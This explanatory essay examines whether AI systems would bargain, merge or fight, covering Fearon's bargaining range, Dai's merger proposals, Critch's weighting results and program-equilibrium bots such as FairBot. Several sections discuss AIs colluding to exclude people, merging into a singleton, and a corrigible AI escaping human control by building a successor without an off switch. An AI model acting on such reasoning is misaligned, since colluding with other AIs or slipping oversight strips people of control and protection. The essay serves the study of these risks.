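# Would AI systems make deals with one another, and what follows if they do not

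## What a deal between AI systems needs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, alone or for a user. When several powerful agents have different goals, each can obstruct the others and also offer them something they lack. They might bargain or fight over land, energy, computing power and influence.

A war between powerful AI systems could wreck the cities, power stations and networks that people depend on. Peace could also harm people, because AI systems that can keep agreements with one another can also agree to shut people out. Economic forecasts also depend on whether AI systems can keep the peace. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out that many discussions of the economy after artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches people across most mental work) assume many independent AIs that trade peacefully under human law and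 property rights.

### One power or several

LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or other agent takes over the world. Several AI systems, or groups that control them, hold power, and none can dominate the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The opposite case is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a machine so far beyond human ability that nobody could thwart it would all qualify. So would a moral code that told its followers to favour one another, once so many agents had adopted it that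 the rest would gain by joining. A multipolar world could therefore become a singleton by agreement, without conquest.

According to Bostrom, every singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. But a bad singleton ruins the whole civilisation, because no rival remains to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would end up with a singleton.

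*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that the first AGI pulls away from its rivals only if it can double its capability in much less time than its lead over the nearest competitor. If a successor takes three to six months to train, which the essay treats as common today, and the competitor is a few months behind, the leader has time for very few doublings. The essay therefore leans weakly towards slower self-improvement, though it describes its whole line of thought as highly speculative. It also divides the multipolar case into a handful of AIs in a rough balance and an almost unlimited population of them. A handful of AIs can negotiate deals directly, while a population of millions needs general rules that bind strangers.

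If several AI systems coexist, two of them may merge by handing their resources to one successor that pursues a compromise between their goals. They may instead keep their separate goals and holdings and trade under common rules, as companies do under contract law. Some may form a coalition that acts against outsiders or excludes them, and the outsiders may be other AIs or people. Or they may fight openly. These outcomes can overlap, since the members of a coalition may trade with one another while they fight everybody else. All of them except open conflict require a deal, which is an agreement under which each party does something it would not otherwise do in return for the other doing the same.

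More cooperation among AIs is not always better for people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AI agents can fail: agents with the same goal may fail to cooperate (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents may cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as sellers in a market should (collusion). Anything that makes promises between AIs more reliable reduces conflict but also makes collusion easier. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) similarly warns that the cooperative skills its own research programme aims to improve in machines can also be used to exclude others, and that some of these skills are similar to those used in coercion.

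Much also depends on whom an AI bargains for. Dafoe and colleagues expect that machine agents will often act for particular humans, as a lawyer or a broker does. Hammond and colleagues argue that conflict could persist even if every such agent served its user faithfully, because the users' own interests may diverge, just as two loyal lawyers can ruin both their clients in a lawsuit. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more generally that an AI can match its specification perfectly, including the specified values, and still make things worse once it acts among other systems that adapt to it.

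When an AI agent bargains for a user, a court can hold that user, whether a person or a company, to the contract, and the user can switch to another agent if this one bargains badly. An AI that bargains for itself is misaligned if its goals conflict with those its developers or users intended, and a misaligned AI has no such user behind it. People are then another party to the negotiation, or part of what the AIs are dividing up.

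### Gains that each side can spoil

Economists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, the agent values that choice by averaging the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Utility functions are the usual starting point because they make it possible to calculate when a deal would benefit an agent, although nobody writes one into a chatbot, and real AI systems may have preferences too messy for one to describe.

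A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. One would expect agents to agree on such changes readily, since nobody loses. The prisoner's dilemma shows why they may not. In this game two players choose at the same moment, and neither sees the other's choice until both have made it. The numbers are utilities:

| | B cooperates | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
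| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A betrays | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by betraying and 3 by cooperating. If B betrays, A gets 1 by betraying and 0 by cooperating. A does better by betraying in both cases, and the same holds for B, so two rational players end with 1 each. If both cooperated instead, they would get 3 each, which would be a Pareto improvement. A promise to cooperate does not help on its own, because it does not change any of the payoffs.

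The players lack a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe its maker will carry out. Dafoe and colleagues give an everyday example of the problem, in which a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second car would make room, but only if the first commits to moving on and not staying in the second car's lane.

The same structure looks more dangerous when the stakes are larger. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) cites work by Salib and Goldstein for the view that several AGIs would, by default, face a many-sided prisoner's dilemma that ends in conflict unless strong mechanisms for trust exist. It also conjectures that if even one of several AGIs would lose nothing, on balance, by trying to seize power, then every equilibrium (an outcome in which no player gains by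 changing its choice alone) involves some conflict. The intuition is that the first to attack forces the rest to react. The conjecture faces an old objection from the study of war, which is that if everybody can foresee this cascade and would lose by it, they have reason to settle beforehand.

### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon turned that objection into a short proof in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>, both greater than zero.

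War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A, and A does better with any peaceful share larger than that. War is worth 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. If A's peaceful share is *x*, B keeps 1 − *x*, and B prefers this to war whenever *x* is smaller than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both sides therefore prefer peace at any share for A between

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

This interval is the bargaining range. In this simple version, where each side values a share in proportion to its size, the interval's width is the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting, so the range exists whenever fighting is costly for at least one side.

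If the prize is worth 100, A has a 0.6 chance of victory and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins, then war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A will accept any share above 50, and B will accept any share above 30, which leaves less than 70 for A. Both sides therefore do better than war with any split that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon's example uses $100, even odds and a cost of $20 each, so war is worth $30 to each side. In whole dollars, every split from 31–69 to 69–31 is better for both.

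When one side is stronger, the range of settlements both would accept shifts in its favor but does not disappear. If A's chance of victory rises to 0.9 and the costs stay at 10, A's share lies between 80 and 100. The weaker side can still bargain because it can inflict damage. If it is certain to lose and can inflict none, A will accept only the entire prize. Fearon's result guarantees that a settlement exists, but not that it is fair. This should worry anyone who hopes that bargaining among AIs will protect people, since people may one day have little chance of winning and little power to inflict damage. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* likewise observes that several equilibria are usually possible and that they can differ sharply in who gains.

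The proof needs three assumptions, and Fearon considers each mild for states. The parties must know there is some true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. The prize must be divisible, or side-payments must make it so. And the parties must not be risk-seeking, which means they must like getting half of the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thinks few leaders have been risk-seeking, though Hitler may have been.

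The condition about risk is less safe to assume for an AI, since his case for it rests on what heads of state are usually like. Suppose two AIs each value a share of the prize by its square, so that half the prize has only a quarter of the value of the whole. A's chance of winning a war is still 0.6, and each would lose a tenth of the value of the whole prize by fighting. A then needs at least 71 of the 100 to prefer peace and B needs at least 55, so no division satisfies both.

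Yet even these two can make a deal. They can draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance that A takes everything, which gives each the same odds as a war without the losses from fighting. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. But the loser of the draw has to hand over the whole prize, and may prefer to fight for it.

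Rational agents nearly always have a bargain available that is better than war. Fearon's main explanations for why they might still fight are that each side may hide or exaggerate its strength and that both may be unable to commit to the terms.

### Four supports

A deal can hold where a bare promise would not if the parties can check each other's intentions, a third party enforces the terms, they expect to deal with each other again, or they share goals. Each of these conditions changes the prisoner's dilemma differently.

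Suppose that A can check what B is going to do before A chooses, and that B knows this. A can then adopt the rule "cooperate only if B is going to cooperate". B can no longer get the 5, because A will betray B if B is going to betray A. B now gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for betraying, so it cooperates. This works only if the check is accurate and A is certain to follow the rule, since A is still tempted to take the 5 after seeing that B will cooperate. Such checks are hard among people but may be easier among programs, whose code another party can in principle inspect.

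An outside enforcer changes the payoffs directly. If a court fines every betrayal by more than 2, betraying a cooperator brings less than 3 and betraying a betrayer brings less than 0, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other side does. AIs that bargain for users may be able to use existing human courts. For AIs stronger than any government, the enforcer would have to be stronger still. It would then resemble one possible singleton that Bostrom described, a machine that secures a few background conditions and otherwise leaves those living under it to run their own affairs. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree early to share some future resources, while neither knows which of them will dominate. AI tools help each side bind itself to the agreement and help third parties enforce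 it.

The prospect of future dealings can keep two players to a deal without an enforcer. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability *d*, and that each player cooperates until the other betrays, then betrays in every later round. Steady cooperation has an expected value of 3/(1 − *d*). A betrayal brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is worth at least as much as betrayal whenever *d* is one half or more.

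*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites many economic studies in which people kept cooperating without a state to police them, and argues that the same logic may extend to AIs far more capable than people. For instance, if people can move between rival AIs, an AI that robs the people under its power risks driving them to a competitor. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the parties have a stake in future dealings. The bleakest case in the paper is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity. Among AIs, the assumption would fail if one could launch a first strike so complete that no further round followed. In the formula, *d* would then fall to zero, making betrayal the better choice.

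Shared goals remove the temptation to betray. Suppose that each player values the other's payoff at some fraction of its own (which assumes that the two utility scales can be compared). Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 plus that fraction of 3, while betraying one is worth 5, because the other side gets nothing. Once the fraction reaches two thirds, cooperation is at least as good as betrayal whatever the other side does, so the goals need not be identical. An agent could pretend to share a goal, so each side would still need to check the other's goals. Even a truly shared goal does not guarantee cooperation, because, as Hammond and colleagues note, agents that want the same thing can still follow incompatible strategies. Two AIs with different goals could also create a common goal by building a single successor to pursue a mixture of both.

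## Two AIs that merge instead of trading

Companies that want to cooperate can sign contracts with one another or combine into a single firm. Wei Dai (2008), a computer engineer, applied that choice to AI systems in *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list about superhuman AI. Companies that trade always bear the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some profitable exchanges because each knows things the other does not. A merged company avoids some of these costs but takes on what economists call agency costs, which arise because managers and employees pursue their own aims instead of the owners'.

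Dai argued that merging might be much more attractive for two AIs than for two companies. The AIs could build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and physical assets. Since the new AI would have no other aims, the agency costs would not recur. The original AIs would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed average. Dai thought this would be much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running.

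One AI might still withhold its assets after the other has handed its own over. The two can remove that temptation by programming the successor to pursue the compromise only if both contribute. If only one contributes, the successor acts exactly as that AI would have acted. The contributor therefore loses nothing if the other cheats, while the cheater gains nothing and misses the benefits of the merger.

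If merging is this easy, the same reasoning applies to the merged AI and the next AI it meets. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, which would then maximise a weighted average of all their original goals. Human goals would count in that average only if some party to the merger cared about them.

For minds that cannot merge, Dai suggested that each member of a group rewrite its own goals into the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party to verify the change. This might stop short of a singleton, because once only two blocs remain there is no third party left to trust. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the idea of changing one's goals for the sake of a deal. Changing its goals can serve an agent's present goals better than changing only its behavior, because other agents may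 respond to the goals themselves. An AI that cares only about paperclips will break a promise as soon as that yields more paperclips, and its partners know it. If it changes its goals to give their interests real weight, and they can see that it has, they can rely on it, and it may end up making more paperclips than before. The change therefore helps only if the AI depends on how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function.

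The fictional story that opens the paper also shows how hard that observation could be. An AI that has changed its goals spends a lot of computing power searching itself for a hidden mechanism that its earlier self might have planted to restore the old ones. If the AI cannot easily rule this out, its partners are even less able to, which supports Dai's preference for a successor that both sides build from scratch.

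### Two sites and a stock of wire

Suppose one AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Site X can produce 10 paperclips or 4 staples per cycle, and site Y can produce 4 paperclips or 10 staples. Each AI owns half of each site. If they work separately, the paperclip AI makes 5 paperclips at X and 2 at Y, and the staple AI makes 2 staples at X and 5 at Y, so each gets 7 per cycle.

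A merged AI that weights the two goals equally compares the possible uses of each whole site. At X, paperclips score 0.5 × 10 = 5 and staples score 0.5 × 4 = 2, so it makes paperclips there. At Y the scores are reversed, so it makes staples. It produces 10 paperclips and 10 staples, which both of the original AIs prefer to 7 of each.

Trade could achieve the same output. The paperclip AI could swap its half of Y for the other's half of X, and each would then make 10. Dai's case for merging therefore depends on the overheads. Suppose policing the swap uses up 1 unit of each AI's output in every cycle, while inspecting the successor uses up 5 units of each AI's output once. After five cycles, each AI has 45 units under either arrangement, and merging is ahead from then on. A way to police trade that used less output would shrink that lead, and one side could lose everything if the inspection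 missed a hidden flaw.

At these two sites the exact weights hardly matter, because any weight on paperclips between about 0.29 and 0.71 leads to the same output. That changes when one resource converts equally well into either product. Suppose the AIs also own 100 units of wire, and each unit can become one paperclip or one staple:

| Weight on paperclips | Output of sites X and Y | Output from the wire |
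|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 14 staples | 100 staples |
| 0.49 | 10 paperclips, 10 staples | 100 staples |
| 0.51 | 10 paperclips, 10 staples | 100 paperclips |
| 0.80 | 14 paperclips | 100 paperclips |

With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, each unit of wire scores 0.51 as a paperclip and 0.49 as a staple, so the successor turns all of it into paperclips. If both weights are exactly 0.5, every division scores the same, and the successor has no reason to choose an even one. Careful tuning can't fully protect the AIs either, because if the successor later learned to make 1.1 staples from a unit of wire, that unit would score 0.539 as staples, and all the wire would become staples.

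The AIs could instead write a fixed split into the successor, such as half the wire for each product. This is crude, because the same rule applied to sites X and Y would return output to 7 of each product. A lottery over the weights avoids this problem. If a random draw sets the paperclip weight at either 0.51 or 0.49 with equal chances, the sites still produce 10 of each product and both AIs have an even chance of getting the wire. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests a third remedy: altering the parties' utility functions slightly so that the best available compromises change gradually with the weights. If each AI valued its product by the square root of the quantity, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would divide the wire 52 to 48. That is a much larger change than Critch has in mind, and any such change gives the successor slightly different goals from its makers'.

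### A successor that neither will accept

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), written less than two months after Dai's first message, describes a case in which two AIs might refuse to merge into any standard expected-utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest average utility. One AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and none otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if they fought a ruinous war or each converted half the universe.

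Suppose a successor in full control could reach the paperclip target with probability 0.9 and the staple target with probability 0.88. If it weights the two goals equally, it pursues only paperclips, so the staple AI refuses to merge. If the weights favour staples enough to make it pursue staples instead, the paperclip AI refuses. A coin toss would give the paperclip AI a 0.45 chance of success and the staple AI a 0.44 chance, and both might well prefer that to war. But a standard maximiser with equal weights values pursuing paperclips at 0.45, pursuing staples at 0.44 and tossing the coin at 0.445. It will pursue paperclips without tossing the coin, because the average of two unequal values is always lower than the larger one.

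Two AIs that are rational by standard decision theory might therefore agree to merge only if the merged AI would be irrational by that theory. Dai inferred that we should not expect AIs to follow this theory, which seems designed for individuals, once they have to represent a group's beliefs and interests.

The result limits what kind of successor the AIs can build, but it does not rule out merging. They could toss the coin first and then build an ordinary maximiser of the winning goal. But, as with a lottery that replaces a war, the loser might refuse to hand over its assets. Dai later showed how this can hurt the weaker side. Suppose country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and they agree to roll a ten-sided die instead. If nobody can enforce the result, A attacks anyway when it loses the roll, and B's chance of being conquered rises from 0.9 to 0.99. A merger can avoid this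 problem by holding the draw after both sides have handed over their assets, so that the loser has nothing left to fight with. Critch's model includes such a draw, in which the machine generates a random number at the start and uses it once to decide which plan to follow from then on.

### Different beliefs

AIs may also disagree about the facts. In Dai's other example, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. The contents are worth 3 units of utility, and each attempt to open it costs $1, which could otherwise buy something worth 2 units. Each AI is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they believe in different ones. Separately, each would try its own combination, for an expected 2.7 units. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 0.45. An attempt would then be worth 1.35 units, less than the 2 units the dollar could otherwise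 buy, so the merged AI would leave the safe alone. The two AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

Critch, an AI researcher, worked out what a successor must do to avoid such losses. He considers two parties, perhaps two countries, that may build one machine to act for both. They have different utility functions and different beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. He asks which plans for the machine are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other, when each party judges by its own beliefs.

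His example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. An even split gives each of them 20. But the robot could give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. This is in effect a bet that each expects to win, and it gives each an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own estimate.

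A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is below one third it gives Bob the cake, if her weight is above two thirds it gives her the cake, and in between it cuts the cake in half, whatever colour it sees. (At exactly one third or two thirds it is indifferent between two of these options, but neither choice gives both people 27.) Critch proved that a Pareto optimal machine must instead choose the action that maximises

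*w*<sub>1</sub> × *P*<sub>1</sub> × *E*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> × *P*<sub>2</sub> × *E*<sub>2</sub>.

Here *w*<sub>1</sub> is the first party's starting weight, *P*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that this party's beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions, and *E*<sub>1</sub> is the utility the first party would now expect from the action. The other three terms are the same quantities for the second party. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Her weight is now nine times his, so the robot gives her the cake.

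The machine thus gives more and more priority to the goals of whichever AI predicted its observations better. If one AI's beliefs gave each observation a probability of 0.6 and the other's gave it 0.5, then after 20 observations the first AI's goals would have about 38 times the weight of the second's. A merger that began on equal terms could end close to a takeover, even though both sides agreed to the rule and followed it.

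According to Critch, the assumption that the parties know each other's beliefs is critical. If Alice learned that Bob had seen something she had not, she would revise her forecast, and they would have less to bet on. AIs that share their evidence before merging might therefore shift their weights much less than the cake example suggests. Dai responded in 2019 that AIs able to merge would adopt a decision procedure that is closed under merging, meaning that two agents who use it can merge into another agent who uses it. He suspected that updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the plan that looked best before it made any observations, might qualify, though he said he had not thought about it much.

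### Doubts about the ease of merging

Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, argued more broadly that AIs would probably coordinate more easily than people can, and on a larger scale. He concluded, among other things, that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The post drew several objections.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that AIs will have explicit utility functions. Even an AI that behaves like a utility maximiser may encode its goals in a neural network, in a form nobody can easily write down. Ngo added that coordination might be harder for AIs than for people. People have bodies, which makes it difficult for them to stay anonymous or hide from punishment, but a program that can copy itself anywhere could break a promise and vanish. AIs may also differ from one another far more than people do, which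 would make it harder for them to predict each other.

Dai replied that two AIs would not need to write their goals down. They could isolate the part of each network that encodes its goals and train a successor on a weighted average of the two outputs. He conceded that they would probably have to look inside the networks to agree on the weights. If some AIs had goals too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate, he expected them to lose out to nearly equally capable AIs that could merge because their goals were separable. His argument assumes that competition lasts long enough for the separable designs to win and that separability does not reduce capability much, and neither assumption is certain.

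In 2023 a LessWrong user raised the same doubt in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, and compared AIs that read each other's source code to people who look at each other's brain scans. Dai replied that AIs that repeatedly improve themselves will probably end up with a utility function or some other stable, explicit record of their values, because it protects them from manipulation and from gradual changes in what they want. He added that even without utility functions, AIs can negotiate and jointly build successors whose values are a compromise. The closest human equivalent he could offer was having and raising children together. He thought AIs with simple values, such as making paperclips, would find both easier, which he considered bad news for people.

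In the 2023 version, the AIs no longer need a formula for their goals, but the single check at construction becomes harder. In 2008 Dai imagined a successor whose goal its makers specify and verify. If the makers train a neural network instead, they can watch the entire process and still not know what the network will pursue once it controls their assets. The LessWrong user's point that such checks would take much better tools for interpreting neural networks therefore applies to a new successor as well as to an existing AI. Dai's claim that merging takes little effort holds only if the AIs can verify what their successor will pursue, which is the same problem human developers face with the AIs.

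The economist Robin Hanson found it implausible on its face that AIs would be vastly better at coordination, and he had written earlier that agents whose values match perfectly may still coordinate quite poorly. Dai answered that most of the difficulty he could see in real-world coordination comes from differences in values, and he asked what the other factors were. Another participant in the discussion suggested that agents must also know that their values match and that the others are willing to cooperate. A full merger avoids much of this problem because it leaves only one decision-maker. The problem could return if the merged AI ran as many copies in distant places that had to act before they could consult one another.

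Dai also made an argument that does not depend on merging. AI designers can explore a far wider range of minds than biological evolution has produced. Some of those minds will be much better at coordination than people are, and competition will favour them. One reply was that evolution often favours organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai said that he meant only cooperation with some mechanism to keep it mutual, so his argument depends on whether AIs can build such a mechanism.

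Two AIs that merge must also decide how much weight each side gets. "Equal weights" has no meaning until they choose units, since a staple AI that counts boxes of 100 instead of single staples has the same preferences but scores a hundredth as much. Critch notes that a machine serving only one party is Pareto optimal too. He also notes that parties have reason to exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, or to misreport their beliefs, to get better terms.

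Dai accepted that the AIs would still have to bargain, but he thought enforcement is usually the larger obstacle. Large companies lose much of their effort to shirking, internal politics and monitoring staff, and no bargain can end these because nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. Similarly, universities reward publications instead of work on the most important problems because publications are easier to verify. These examples are persuasive for organisations whose members are already committed to working together, but less so for two powers that each want most of the same prize, because their main obstacle may be agreeing on how to divide it.

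### AIs that people can shut down

AI safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In his 2019 post Dai argued that such an AI would seemingly be unable to merge with one that is not corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way. A corrigible AI must make sure that people can also shut down or change any successor it builds. Somebody outside the deal could then stop the successor or rewrite its goals after the handover, so the other party could rely on the compromise only as long as that person chose not to interfere. If the successor had no off switch, the corrigible AI would have escaped human control by merging. Two corrigible AIs with different overseers face a similar problem, because they have to settle whose instructions the successor will obey.

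Dai concluded that a safety approach meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. How much an AI loses by being unable to merge depends on how well it can trade. In the factory example, two AIs that can neither merge nor trade get 7 units each per cycle, compared with 10 each if they merge. If they can trade, giving up 1 unit each to do so, they get 9 each, so reliable contracts would recover two thirds of the loss. If AIs reinvest their output, the remaining gap would widen over time.

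Corrigible AIs can also coordinate without merging. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, observed that companies stop growing partly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved. If copies of one AGI did all the work and all served the chief executive, the costs from conflicting values would almost disappear, with no need for explicit utility functions. Such a company could grow far larger than any today. Dai thought it quite plausible that some countries would go further and place all their productive resources under one AGI, perhaps one that served a supreme leader or a small group, to outcompete countries that did not. Human control would then put AIs at little disadvantage, but very few people might hold that control.

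If their AIs cannot merge, the owners could still build one machine together, as two countries consider doing in Critch's paper. They would still need to agree on who can switch it off. If either country can stop the machine alone, each can threaten to do so whenever it wants better terms. If both must agree to stop it, neither can withdraw from the compromise alone, even when it thinks the machine has gone wrong.

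## Two programs that can read each other's code

Two AIs that keep their separate goals can still cooperate if each can check what the other will do. If only A checks B, A can choose to cooperate only if B does, and B then gains by cooperating. But if B also checks A, each choice depends on the other, and it isn't obvious how either AI can decide.

Computer scientists study this problem with a prisoner's dilemma played once between two programs. Two owners each submit a program, and each program receives the other's code before choosing a move. As before, each program scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it scores 5 and the other scores 0.

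### Exact copies

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither owner could do better by submitting a different program while the other owner's program stayed the same. Two programs that always betray meet this definition, so the bad outcome of the ordinary game remains possible. But cooperation can now be an equilibrium too. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and betrays otherwise. If both owners submit it, each gets 3, and an owner who switches to any other program is betrayed and gets at most 1.

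Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and credit Howard and McAfee with earlier versions. CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, so if one owner adds a comment that changes nothing about how the program runs, the two programs betray each other. Owners could add a list of other acceptable programs, but they would have to think of every suitable partner in advance. Two AIs from different developers would almost never have identical code, so CliqueBots would cooperate with their own copies and betray everyone else.

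### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues designed FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and betrays otherwise. Such a proof is possible in principle because a program's move follows from its code by fixed rules, so "this program cooperates with that one" is a mathematical statement. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can betray FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

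FairBot betrays a program that always betrays, because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate, and it cooperates with one that always cooperates, because the proof is trivial. When two FairBots play each other, each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, but the other's choice depends on the same kind of search. Mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal both seem consistent with their code.

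A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S itself. Surprisingly, even a reliable system cannot prove that sentence for every S. When S is a false statement such as "0 = 1", proving the sentence would amount to the system proving its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do.

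Let S be the statement "FairBot 1 and FairBot 2 both cooperate". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then there is also a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates and a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates.
2. FairBot 2 finds the proof about FairBot 1, so it cooperates. FairBot 1 finds the proof about FairBot 2, so it cooperates too.
3. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it.
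4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S itself.
5. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, so it also covers FairBots written in different programming languages, and even many that use different axioms. Cooperation is also stable. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), an equilibrium requires that the two programs cooperate and that neither owner gains by switching programs. An owner who replaces their FairBot with a program that betrays the other FairBot gets 1 instead of 3, because there is no longer a proof that the owner's program will cooperate.

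Small changes to the rule can reverse the result. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will betray it. Two copies of this program betray each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's, because Löb's theorem works just as well with "betray" in place of "cooperate". *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) presents several such surprises and lists ten open problems. One of them was to determine what happens when FairBot meets the friendlier-sounding program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues solved it for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Swapping the words "cooperate" and "betray" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a betrayer, so FairBot betrays and the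 other program cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot too generous because it cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, getting 3 when it could get 5 by betraying them. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would betray a program that always betrays. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators. They defend this by pointing to the common cold virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, though nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading it to friends. If powerful AIs followed PrudentBot's rule, anyone unable to make their cooperation conditional would get nothing in return for it.

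### Limited computation and simulation

A search through all possible proofs might never end, so a real FairBot needs a limit on the length of proof it considers. Two FairBots with such a limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves this by extending Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length, so neither program needs an endless chain of proofs about the other's proofs.

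The search remains impractical because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues determined what their programs would do by proving theorems about them instead of running the searches. This left some pairings undecided, because a program's move in them depends on a proof that another program's search has failed. Duclaux and colleagues showed that such proofs cannot always fit within the same limit as the search, and nobody knows whether the ones needed for these pairings fit.

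In 2019 the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. The rest of the time, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If it always simulated, two copies of it would simulate each other without end. The 5 per cent chance ends the chain of simulations after 20 runs on average, when one of them cooperates outright. Each simulation then copies the one below it, so both programs cooperate.

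The drawback is that a program that always betrays would get 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise. Its average of 1.2 is still far less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that simulators of this kind and proof-based FairBots cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the simulator does too, so Löb's theorem applies as before.

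Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved in 2010 that conditional commitments can sustain every feasible outcome of any two-player game that gives each player at least as much as it can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by betraying. Suppose A and B agree to toss a coin. On heads both cooperate, and on tails B cooperates while A betrays. A's expected payoff is then 4 and B's is 1.5. If B's program departs from the agreement, A's program betrays and B gets at most 1, so B is better off accepting.

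The theorem thus covers very unequal deals as well as fair ones, and it does not determine which the players will reach. Two programs committed to different splits could both end up with less than either split would give them. Barasz and colleagues likewise noted that versions of their programs for other games may leave the players with an unsolved bargaining problem.

### Language models as players

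Programmers found it hard to use these ideas in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in an open tournament of such programs in 2013, the top three entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models offer another approach because they can read a program and judge what it will do without a formal proof.

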